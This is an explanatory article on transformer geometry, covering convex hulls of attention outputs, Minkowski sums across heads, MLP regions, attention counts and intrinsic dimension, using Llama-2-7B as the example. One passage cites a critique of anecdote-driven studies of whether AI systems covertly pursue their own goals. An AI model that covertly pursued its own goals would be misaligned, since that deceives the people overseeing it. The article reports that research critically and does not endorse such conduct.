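# Geometric analysis of transformers: attention geometry, MLP regions and intrinsic dimension

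## The parts of a transformer layer and three ways to measure its geometry

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly every current large language model. It turns each token of a text (a word or word fragment) into a long list of numbers, called a vector, then changes these vectors step by step and uses the last one to predict the next token. A vector of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so one can study a transformer geometrically by asking where in the space a vector can end up, which side of each boundary it falls on, and how many directions a collection of vectors spreads over. Some answers follow from the network's formulas and hold for any trained model, while others have to be measured and differ from model to model.

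The numerical example throughout is Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 with its parameters open to download. It is old by now, but much of the geometric work used it and its layers are simple. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, lists its dimensions:

| Quantity | Symbol | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each token vector | $d$ | 4,096 |
| Layers | $L$ | 32 |
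| Attention heads per layer | $H$ | 32 |
| Length of a query, key or value vector ($d/H$) | $d_h$ | 128 |
| Hidden units in each MLP | $m$ | 11,008 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | | 32,000 |

### One layer, step by step

The model starts by looking up each token in a table of 32,000 vectors. From then on it keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, written $x_i$ for token $i$. A layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both normalise the stream, compute something from the result, and add it back. In the form that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give for the Llama family, one layer is

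$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(n_1,\dots,n_i), \qquad n_j = \mathrm{Norm}(x_j),$$
$$x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_i')).$$

Nothing overwrites the stream. After 32 layers it equals the vector from the table plus 64 block outputs.

**Normalisation.** Llama-2 uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}} = g \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

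Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the vector, $g$ is a learned list of scaling factors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Without $g$, every output has length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so all normalised vectors lie on a sphere of radius 64. The factors in $g$ stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid centred on the origin, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. Zhang and Sennrich proposed the method in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) as a form of LayerNorm that needs less computation, because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. They found comparable quality with 7% to 64% less running time. Most open-weight language models since 2023 have adopted the method, according to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026).

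Because of normalisation, a block receives the direction of a stream vector but not its length, so multiplying $x_i$ by ten leaves the normalised vector unchanged. This matters when measuring distances between token vectors, because Sun and colleagues found a few tokens whose stream vectors have values several orders of magnitude larger than usual in a handful of coordinates. The same tokens can therefore have quite different relative distances before and after normalisation.

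**Attention.** Each of the 32 heads in a layer has its own three matrices, and with them makes three vectors of length 128 from every normalised token vector: a query $q_i = W_Q n_i$, a key $k_i = W_K n_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V n_i$. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$ (later tokens are off limits, since the model has to predict them):

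$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The middle formula, the softmax, turns arbitrary scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which sum to one and are all positive, even for very low scores. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the value vectors. Llama also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. It doesn't rotate the values, so within a layer, position affects the weights of the average but not the vectors being averaged.

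To return to 4,096 dimensions, each head multiplies its output by a further matrix $W_O^{(h)}$ with 4,096 rows and 128 columns, and the layer adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)}\, o_i^{(h)}.$$

Many descriptions instead join the 32 head outputs end to end and multiply once by a large matrix. The result is the same, but the sum is more useful for geometry because it keeps each head's contribution separate. It also shows that a single head can change the 4,096-dimensional stream only within a subspace of at most 128 dimensions.

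**The MLP.** In its plain form the MLP has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 n + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$, with its entry in $b_1$, belongs to one hidden unit. The oldest common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. A unit with a negative input is off and outputs 0, and a unit with a positive input passes it on unchanged. GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and SiLU (also called Swish), $z/(1+e^{-z})$, replace ReLU's corner at zero with a smooth curve. At $z=-1$, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27, so the smooth functions have no sharp threshold at which a unit switches off.

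Current models mostly use a gated MLP with three matrices. The version in Llama-2 is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,n) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,n)\big).$$

Every hidden unit now computes two signals from the same input, passes one (the gate) through SiLU, and multiplies the two. Replacing SiLU with GELU gives GEGLU, and with ReLU gives ReGLU. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared these variants at equal parameter count on a task of filling in missing text. After full training, the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with plain ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. The gain is modest, and Shazeer had no explanation for it. To keep the parameter count equal despite the third matrix, he cut the number of hidden units by a third. *LLaMA* (2023), which describes the predecessor of Llama-2, follows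 the same rule. Two thirds of $4d$ is about 10,923, and rounding up gives the 11,008 in the table.

The four attention matrices in each layer hold $4 \times 4096^2$, or 67 million, parameters, and the three MLP matrices hold $3 \times 4096 \times 11008$, or 135 million. The 32 layers, plus one table for embedding input tokens and another for predicting output tokens, total 6.7 billion parameters, rounded to 7B in the model's name. The MLP holds two thirds of each layer's parameters, which is one reason not to study attention alone.

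The MLP formula still describes the models of 2026, as Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* reports that SwiGLU has replaced functions like GELU. It also reports that grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, has largely replaced the arrangement above. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 already used grouped-query attention, with 64 heads sharing 8 sets. Sharing keys and values doesn't change the softmax or the averaging.

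Some models depart further by mixing different kinds of layer. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 17 of 27 model releases from 2026 as hybrids. Some hybrids only alternate attention over the whole text with attention over a recent window, which is still softmax averaging, but over fewer tokens. Others replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the past into a memory of fixed size. Qwen3.8-27B has three recurrent layers for each layer of full attention. All eleven leading open-weight models in the survey keep some layers that retrieve individual tokens. Results about softmax weights apply to those layers but not to the recurrent ones.

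### Hyperplanes, hulls, affine dimension and AUC

A hyperplane is a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a straight line across a sheet of paper or a wall that cuts a room in two. It is the set of points $x$ with $w \cdot x = c$ for some fixed vector $w$ and number $c$, and the points with $w \cdot x > c$ lie on one side of it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) points out that when LayerNorm subtracts the mean, it removes the part of a vector that lies along the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$. The entries of the resulting vector sum to zero, and the vectors with that property form a hyperplane. A ReLU unit also has a hyperplane, which is the set of inputs on the boundary between the unit being off and on.

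The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the points are nails in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, including the band itself. The hull of two points is a line segment, the hull of three points not on one line is a triangle, and the hull of four points not in one plane is a tetrahedron.

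The affine dimension of a set is the dimension of the smallest flat space, such as a line or plane, that contains it. For points $v_1,\dots,v_k$, it is the number of linearly independent vectors among the differences $v_2 - v_1, \dots, v_k - v_1$, so it is at most $k-1$. A triangle has affine dimension 2 even in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If its corners fall on one line, the dimension drops to 1.

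AUC (area under the curve) is a score for detectors, and several tests of geometric measures are detection tasks. For a detector that gives higher numbers to texts it rates as more likely to be toxic, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. If three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six toxic-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

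Researchers prefer AUC to plain accuracy when one class is rare. One test set in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) has 63 mathematics texts among 67,049. A program that never answered "mathematics" would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but its AUC would be only 50%. AUC depends only on how a detector's scores rank the texts, so when toxic texts are very rare, a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms.

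### The three measures

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, with positive weights that sum to one, so it lies in the convex hull of those vectors. For the fifth token of a text, the hull has five corners and at most four dimensions, in a 128-dimensional value space. The sum of the heads' outputs lies in a larger shape, the Minkowski sum of their hulls. The attention count, a related but cruder measure, is the number of tokens whose weight exceeds some threshold. It indicates how many corners noticeably affect the output.

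**Which MLP region a token falls in.** Each hidden unit of a ReLU MLP switches on or off at a hyperplane in the input space, and together these hyperplanes divide the space into regions. Two inputs lie in the same region when the same units are on for both, and within a region the MLP acts as a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. One can record a token's region as a pattern of 11,008 on-or-off signs, one per hidden unit, and measure the token's distance to the nearest boundary. Gated MLPs have no sharp off state, so for Llama-2 one uses the sign of the gate signal instead.

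**Intrinsic dimension.** The vectors that many tokens have at the same layer form a cloud in 4,096 dimensions, but the cloud may not spread in all of them. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying within it. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because an ant on it can walk in only two independent directions, but its linear dimension is 3, because it takes three straight axes to hold the sheet. Researchers can't calculate the intrinsic dimension of token vectors from a formula, so they estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points.

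Every input to the model, even a string of random tokens, has an attention count and a region at every layer. A single point has no intrinsic dimension, but researchers can estimate one for any sufficiently large collection of points. This coverage matters because striking single examples are weak evidence about how a system behaves. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Lessons from a Chimp*, using ape-language research from the 1960s and 1970s. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and such anecdotes persuaded many researchers that apes could form sentences. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote and shortage of control conditions in studies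 of whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. A quantity that exists for every input makes controls possible, because researchers can compute it for thousands of harmless texts as well as for an alarming one. Only experiments can show whether the quantity tracks anything of interest.

Two papers brought these ideas together. In work first circulated in December 2023, Balestriero and colleagues derived the hull of the attention output and the regions of the MLP for models such as Llama-2, and used statistics of the regions to detect toxic text. Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the argument to reasoning. They argue that when more tokens receive substantial attention, the input to the MLP can vary in more dimensions, so it can reach more MLP regions and the layer can represent more complicated functions.

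Both papers call the attention count an "intrinsic dimension". The count comes from one token's attention weights, not from a cloud of points or distances between neighbours, so it may not agree with an intrinsic dimension in the usual sense. Their layer equation also differs slightly from the one above because it adds the layer's original input back after the MLP, whereas Llama-2 adds the stream that already includes the attention output. This difference does not change the hulls or the regions.

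## Where the output of an attention layer can lie

### One head and its hull

A head's output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the value vectors it can see, so it lies in their convex hull:

$$o_i \in \mathrm{conv}\{v_1,\dots,v_i\}.$$

Balestriero and colleagues state this as a lemma, and the proof needs nothing more. It doesn't depend on training, or on how the head computes its scores. The tutorial *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes the property as interpolation without extrapolation. Along any direction $u$, the output can go no further than the value vectors do:

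$$\min_{j\le i}\, u\cdot v_j \;\le\; u\cdot o_i \;\le\; \max_{j\le i}\, u\cdot v_j.$$

Later tokens can't change earlier value vectors, so the hull for each token contains the hull for the token before it. The first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1, so its hull is the single point $v_1$, which is its output whatever the query.

*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) draws two conclusions, and both need correction. The first is that a head can't easily output zero. The paper makes an exception only for value vectors that are themselves zero, but two opposite vectors with weight 0.5 each also average to zero. The exact condition is that the hull contains the origin, so no choice of scores brings the output to zero if all the value vectors point to the same side of the origin. The second is that averaging can only reduce the spread of vectors across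 tokens. By the inequality above, this is true of the range, but not of the variance. Suppose four value vectors have the coordinates 0, 1, 0 and 0 along some axis, and the third token attends almost entirely to the second. The outputs can then be close to 0, 1, 1 and 0, with a larger variance.

The distance from a vector $o$ to a hull is the minimum of $\lVert o - \sum_j \alpha_j v_j\rVert$ over weights $\alpha_j$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. Standard software can compute it as a quadratic program. For outputs of ordinary attention, the distance is zero, apart from rounding. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) applies this method to a modified form of attention, testing 600 combinations of position and head in each of four layers, and finds outputs outside the hull. Some mechanisms closely related to softmax averaging are therefore not confined to the hull.

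### Several heads: the Minkowski sum

Each head multiplies its output by its own matrix $W_O^{(h)}$. Multiplying an average by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each vector first and then averaging, so the hull of the value vectors becomes the hull of the vectors $p_j^{(h)} = W_O^{(h)} v_j^{(h)}$. The layer then adds one point from each head's hull. The set of all such sums is the Minkowski sum, written with $\oplus$, and this gives the theorem of Balestriero and colleagues:

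$$\mathrm{Attn}_i \in \mathrm{conv}\{p_1^{(1)},\dots,p_i^{(1)}\} \oplus \dots \oplus \mathrm{conv}\{p_1^{(H)},\dots,p_i^{(H)}\}.$$

The smallest interesting case has two heads and three tokens in a plane. Let head 1 have the vectors (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2) for tokens 1, 2 and 3, and let head 2 have (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Each head's hull is a triangle. If each head put all its weight on one token, there would be nine possible sums:

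| | Head 2 on token 1: (1,1) | Head 2 on token 2: (1,0) | Head 2 on token 3: (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 on token 1: (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| Head 1 on token 2: (2,0) | (3,1) | (3,0) | (2,1) |
| Head 1 on token 3: (0,2) | (1,3) | (1,2) | (0,3) |

Six of the nine points are the corners of a hexagon: (1,0), (3,0), (3,1), (1,3), (0,3) and (0,1). The other three, (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2), are inside it. Every output of the layer lies in this hexagon. For instance, if head 1 has weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its output is (0.5, 0.5). If head 2 has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its output is (0.5, 0.7), and the layer's output is (1.0, 1.2).

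In this example, separate heads enlarge the region where the output can lie, because head 1 can attend to one token while head 2 attends to another. The hexagon has an area of 6.5. If both heads had to use the same weights, the output would lie in the triangle with corners (1,1), (3,0) and (0,3), which has an area of 1.5.

After attention, the layer adds the old stream vector $x_i$, which moves the whole set without changing its shape. Normalisation then projects the flat-sided set onto a curved surface, and the MLP receives this projection.

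### The bound on dimension

Balestriero and colleagues also give an upper bound on the dimension of the set. For each head they count the attention weights above zero, and they add the counts over the heads. Softmax weights are never zero, though, so each head's count is simply the number of visible tokens, and the bound is always $H \times i$. It depends on the token's position and on nothing else in the text. (On a computer, extremely small weights do round to zero, but then the count depends on the number format.)

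The bound is also slightly loose, because $i$ points span at most $i-1$ dimensions and a head at most $d_h$. Therefore

$$\dim \le H \times \min(i-1,\; d_h).$$

For Llama-2-7B the two versions give these values:

| Token $i$ | Count of weights above zero, $32\,i$ | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 160 | 128 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 4,064 |
| 129 | 4,128 | 4,096 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 4,096 |

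The sharper bound reaches all 4,096 dimensions of the stream at token 129, roughly a hundred words into a text, and from then on it no longer restricts where the output can lie. Balestriero and colleagues take the theorem as a first hint of why longer and richer prompts often lead to better answers. The bound supports the claim about length only for the first 129 tokens, and it doesn't support the claim about richness.

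Real value vectors don't fill the space that the bound allows. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) measured how many directions it takes to hold 90% of the total squared length of each head's value vectors in the final layer of a pretrained model. For most heads, fewer than half of the available directions were enough. The remaining directions hold the other 10%, so these hulls are better thought of as thin than flat.

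Adding the heads doesn't make up for this. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors of each type from Llama-3.1-8B and measured their effective rank, a form of linear dimension. With $\sigma_k$ for the singular values of the centred data (the amount of spread along each principal direction), it is

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

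If all directions have the same spread, the effective rank equals the number of directions. Two directions with singular values 3 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.75. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern recurred in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. They then deleted the attention output and restored it one principal direction at a time. Restoring 39.1% of the directions recovered 99% of the lost predictive performance, compared with 95.3% for the MLP output.

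Wang and colleagues trace many of the lost dimensions to the output matrices. Thirty-two subspaces of 128 dimensions add up to 4,096 only if none of them overlap, and in trained models they do. This finding helps in training sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use to break activations into interpretable features by rebuilding each vector from a few learned directions. On attention outputs, many of those directions are never used. In an autoencoder with a million features, they cut the unused share from 87% to below 1% by starting the directions inside the subspace that the outputs occupy and changing the optimiser.

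These percentages describe outputs pooled from many texts, whereas the theorem describes the possible outputs for one token in one text. The pooled outputs can fill many dimensions even when each token's set of possible outputs is small, because those sets lie in different places.

### The attention count

Since counting weights above zero gives the same number for every text of a given length, Balestriero and colleagues use a higher threshold in their experiments. They count a token if its weight exceeds a tenth of the largest weight in that head:

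$$C_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \#\big\{\, j \le i \,:\; a_{ij}^{(h)} > 0.1 \times \max_k a_{ik}^{(h)} \big\}.$$

This is the attention count, which their code computes for the last token of a prompt and sums over all the heads in a layer. For Llama-2-7B, it therefore lies between 32, when one token dominates in every head, and $32\,i$. They chose the factor 0.1 from data, not from the theorem. They divided each attention weight by the largest in its head, plotted the distribution for their prompts on four toxic topics, and found a bend near 0.1.

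The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so under the rule a token counts exactly when its score is within $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ of the top score. The rule therefore ignores the total weight of the uncounted tokens.

Two common alternatives do take account of it. The exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_j a_j \log a_j)$, is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. One over the sum of squared weights, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, also equals $n$ for $n$ equal weights, but it depends more heavily on the largest ones. The table compares all three for a single head:

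| Attention weights | Attention count | Exponential of entropy | $1/\sum a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: ten tokens at 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Peaked: one token at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First token at 0.55, nine at 0.05 | 1 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| First token at 0.46, nine at 0.06 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| First token at 0.5, 1,000 at 0.0005 | 1 | 63 | 4.0 |

The measures agree on flat weights and nearly agree on peaked ones. They diverge when the first token dominates, as it often does in trained models, where it is called an attention sink. Between the third and fourth rows, the first token's weight falls by 9 percentage points. The entropy measure rises only from 5.3 to 6.5, but the attention count rises from 1 to 10 because all nine other tokens cross the threshold together. In the last row the count is 1, although half of the output comes from the other thousand tokens. A change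 in the count can thus reflect a small change in the first token's weight, so anyone who uses the count should check whether leaving that token out changes the result.

The count has a limited geometric meaning. Let $\delta$ be the total weight of the uncounted tokens in a head. The output is then $(1-\delta)$ times a point in the hull of the counted tokens' value vectors, plus $\delta$ times a point in the hull of the others. The output therefore lies within $\delta D$ of the counted tokens' hull, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two value vectors. For the peaked weights in the table, $\delta$ is 0.09, and this hull is a fair approximation. In the third row, $\delta$ is 0.45, and the output can be almost half of $D$ away from the only counted token's value vector.

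None of the three measures uses the value vectors. If ten tokens have equal weights and identical value vectors, each measure gives 10, but the convex hull of those vectors is a single point. A high attention count therefore allows the hull to have a high dimension but does not guarantee it.

### What a head can reach

For a given text, a head produces one point in its hull. The hull contains every output the head could produce if the attention weights changed and the value vectors stayed fixed, but a real head may not be able to produce every set of weights.

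An attention head with fixed keys and values may reach only part of the convex hull of its value vectors. Suppose the queries and keys are one-dimensional and three tokens have the keys 0, 1 and 2. For a query $q$ the scores are 0, $q$ and $2q$, so with $t = e^q$ the attention weights are in the proportion $1 : t : t^2$. As $q$ varies, the output moves along a curve inside the triangle formed by the three value vectors, from near the first to near the third. It never comes close to the second, because the middle token's weight is never more than one third. Even in 128 dimensions, a token whose key is an average of other tokens' keys can never score higher than all of them.

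Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, show that a head can reach its whole hull if, as the query varies, its scores can take any combination of values, up to a shared additive constant, which doesn't change the softmax weights. This follows because, for any positive weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1, the scores $s_j = \log \alpha_j$ produce those weights, so a query that gives those scores makes the head output the corresponding point. Strictly, the head can only approach the hull's edges and corners, since no softmax weight is zero.

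In Llama-2 the scores of $i$ tokens depend on a query with 128 entries, so they can vary in at most 128 dimensions, or 129 with the added constant. The condition therefore fails for every token after the 129th, and Llama-2's context can hold 4,096 tokens. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, because in a long text many different sets of weights give the same output, and only one of them has to be attainable. For example, if each value vector equalled its key, every interior point of the hull would be the output for some query, however many tokens there were. Trained heads fall somewhere between this case and the curve in the triangle. In practice, normalisation also fixes the length of the vectors from which the queries are computed (up to the learned scaling). This limits the size of the queries and therefore the differences between scores, which keeps the output some distance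 from the corners.

In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) asked a related question about all the tokens at once. Given a text and a desired table of attention weights, with one entry per pair of tokens, does some choice of query and key matrices produce that table? If the token vectors are linearly independent and the head size is at least the number of tokens, any table of positive weights can be produced. If the head size is smaller, some tables can't be. They saw a possible effect in BERT-large, a 2018 language model trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. It scored 90.9 on a question-answering test with 8 heads of size 128, and 90.5 with 32 heads of size 32. The difference is small, and current models work well with texts far longer than their head size.

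The limit matters more on some artificial tasks. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers of various sizes failed to solve regression problems given in the prompt unless the head size was nearly as large as the input dimension. Compressing the inputs of such tasks into fewer dimensions loses information that the answer depends on, which may be less true of language.

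When one score is well above the rest, the output does get close to a corner. Fel and colleagues show that its distance from the winning value vector is at most

$$D \sum_{j \ne j^*} e^{-(s_{j^*} - s_j)},$$

where $j^*$ is the token with the highest score. If that token leads 99 others by 10 each, the sum is about 0.0045, so the output is within half a percent of $D$ of the corner. In the limit each head simply picks one token, and the queries that pick the same token form a region with flat boundaries.

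### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Fel and colleagues go on to propose that hulls describe more than a single attention output. They studied DINOv2, an image model that learned from pictures without labels. It cuts an image into 256 patches and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each, plus five extra tokens. According to their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, all the vectors at a layer come from one fixed collection of polytopes $P_1,\dots,P_m$ (shapes with flat sides, such as triangles and tetrahedra). The corners of the polytopes are archetypes, or landmark vectors. The hypothesis has two parts:

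$$\mathcal{X} = P_1 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m, \qquad x = \sum_{t \in S} (\text{a weighted average of the archetypes of } P_t), \quad |S| \ll m.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible vectors and $S$ is the small group of polytopes that a particular token uses. A patch of a rabbit's fur might combine a point near "rabbit" in a polytope of animals, a point near "brown" in one of colours, and a point near "fluffy" in one of textures. (A Minkowski sum takes a point from every polytope, so the two parts fit together only if the unused polytopes can contribute zero.)

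The rival view is the linear representation hypothesis, in which a vector is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions from a large dictionary, and each direction stands for a concept. If a concept is a direction, moving a vector further that way keeps strengthening the concept, whereas if it is a landmark, moving the vector helps only until it reaches the landmark. Fel and colleagues suggest that this limit could explain why steering a model along a direction often stops working at high strength.

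The theorem on attention makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't imply it. The corners of an attention hull are value vectors, which change with every image, but the archetypes are supposed to be fixed. The residual stream also contains the outputs of MLPs, which aren't averages.

Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from the last layer of DINOv2, and call them preliminary.

**Paths between tokens.** They moved in a straight line from one token vector to another and measured the distance to the nearest real token vectors. The line soon moved away from the data. A path that stepped between near neighbours stayed close, and they interpreted such paths as walks along the faces of polytopes. This is weak support because the second path runs through real data points, so it must stay close to them. A more serious problem is that a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so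 it contains every straight line between its points. The hypothesis fits this result only if real tokens occupy just part of the sum, and any curved cloud of points would give the same result.

Fel and colleagues rebuilt the token vectors of an image as weighted averages of a few archetypes, which themselves had to be averages of that image's tokens. About ten archetypes gave an error as low as a sparse autoencoder's. They find this striking because a random point in a high-dimensional space almost never lies in the convex hull of a few others. This is the best of the three results, but the comparison is uneven because the archetypes are fitted to a single image, while the autoencoder's 32,000 directions have to serve all images. Fel and colleagues also found that a few principal directions hold most of the variance within an image, and a small set of well-chosen points can enclose much of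 a cloud of points like that. The test uses only one polytope, so it isn't evidence for a sum of several polytopes.

**Blocks of archetypes.** They recorded which archetypes tokens use together and sorted the resulting table by cluster. Bright blocks appeared along the diagonal, as expected if the archetypes belonged to separate polytopes. But sorting by cluster tends to bring out blocks in any correlated data.

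DINOv2's training may also favour landmarks, because it rewards the model for matching images and patches to two sets of 128,000 prototypes, with a softmax over each set. Fel and colleagues make no claim about other models, and their work does not test the hypothesis on language models.

### Why the summands can't be recovered

Suppose the hypothesis is true. One would then like to start from the vectors at a layer and work out the polytopes, and with them the concepts. Fel and colleagues prove that the vectors alone don't determine the answer. Their argument uses the support function of a set, which gives for each direction $u$ how far the set extends that way:

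$$h_{\mathcal{X}}(u) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} u \cdot x, \qquad h_{A \oplus B}(u) = h_A(u) + h_B(u).$$

Splitting a convex set into summands therefore amounts to writing its support function as a sum. Each term must itself be the support function of a convex set, a condition that the paper's general proof does not address. The split is still not unique, because any convex set can be split into two smaller copies of itself. The paper's example is a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. The horizontal segment is also the sum of two shorter ones, whose lengths can be chosen in infinitely many ways.

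The hexagon from the two-head example shows that the ambiguity goes beyond size. It consists of the points with $0 \le x \le 3$, $0 \le y \le 3$ and $1 \le x+y \le 4$. Two triangles produced it, but the following four shapes have exactly the same sum:

- the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1)
- the segment from (0,0) to (1,0)
- the segment from (0,0) to (0,1)
- the segment from (0,1) to (1,0)

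A head produces a segment when its value vectors lie on one line. So the hexagon alone doesn't determine whether two heads or four produced it, or which tokens were the corners.

This limits methods that use only the vectors of one layer, as sparse autoencoders usually do. Someone with access to the whole model can avoid the limit by reading each head's value vectors and attention weights and computing every hull directly. Fel and colleagues conclude that the search for concepts should use this information and earlier layers.

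### Random concepts form polytopes too

Fel and colleagues cite *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), as a precedent for their hypothesis. Park and colleagues study the output vectors, one for each token, that a model uses to predict the next token. They first rescale these vectors so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening), then compute a vector for an attribute such as "bird" from the tokens that have it. A category such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish becomes a polytope with four corners. They also derive that the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from it to a narrower one such as "mammal". They tested this on more than 900 concepts in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

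Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on concepts that shouldn't have any geometry. They used five made-up categories, each listing around a hundred unrelated objects, and these formed the same kind of polytope as the animals did. The animal categories also formed this kind of polytope when the researchers replaced the trained output table with random numbers.

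The reason is that four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which almost never happens by chance in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. A further random point will almost surely lie outside the tetrahedron. Random vectors in this many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B. Whitening brings the vectors even closer to perpendicular.

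Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the perpendicular pattern survived, because the tokens of a narrow concept are also tokens of the broad one. When they estimated the two concepts from separate tokens, the pattern disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones, which is good evidence that the model's geometry reflects the hierarchy of concepts. Park also disputed a plot in which Golechha and colleagues had presented joy and sadness as perpendicular, because they had never estimated a vector for joy. The reply gives much less support for the original reading of polytopes. Park describes the contribution as a definition of concept vectors that have a length as well as a direction, from which polytopes follow. Because the polytopes follow from the definition, they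 are not evidence of what a model has learned.

The control therefore undermines the inference that the existence of a polytope implies a learned category. It doesn't affect the hull lemma or the Minkowski sum theorem, which hold for random weights as well as trained ones and aren't claims about concepts. It doesn't directly refute the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis either, since Fel and colleagues worked with the internal vectors of an image model and Park and colleagues explicitly left internal vectors aside. But it removes much of the support for the hypothesis from language models. A comparable control for DINOv2 would repeat the three tests on random points with the same mean and covariance as each image's tokens.

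## What many layers of attention do to the tokens

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of value vectors, and a model repeats this step in every layer. Repeated averaging tends to make the tokens' vectors more alike. In the extreme case, where every token can attend to all the others and a head weights them equally, a single step gives every token the same output, the mean of the value vectors.

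In a language model each token sees only itself and earlier tokens (causal attention), which slows the process down. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 6 and 6 along some axis, and each takes the plain average of what it can see:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| After 1 step | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| After 2 steps | 0 | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| After 3 steps | 0 | 0.75 | 1.28 |

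The first token sees only itself and never moves. The others approach it, and the second token's distance halves at each step.

### Rank collapse

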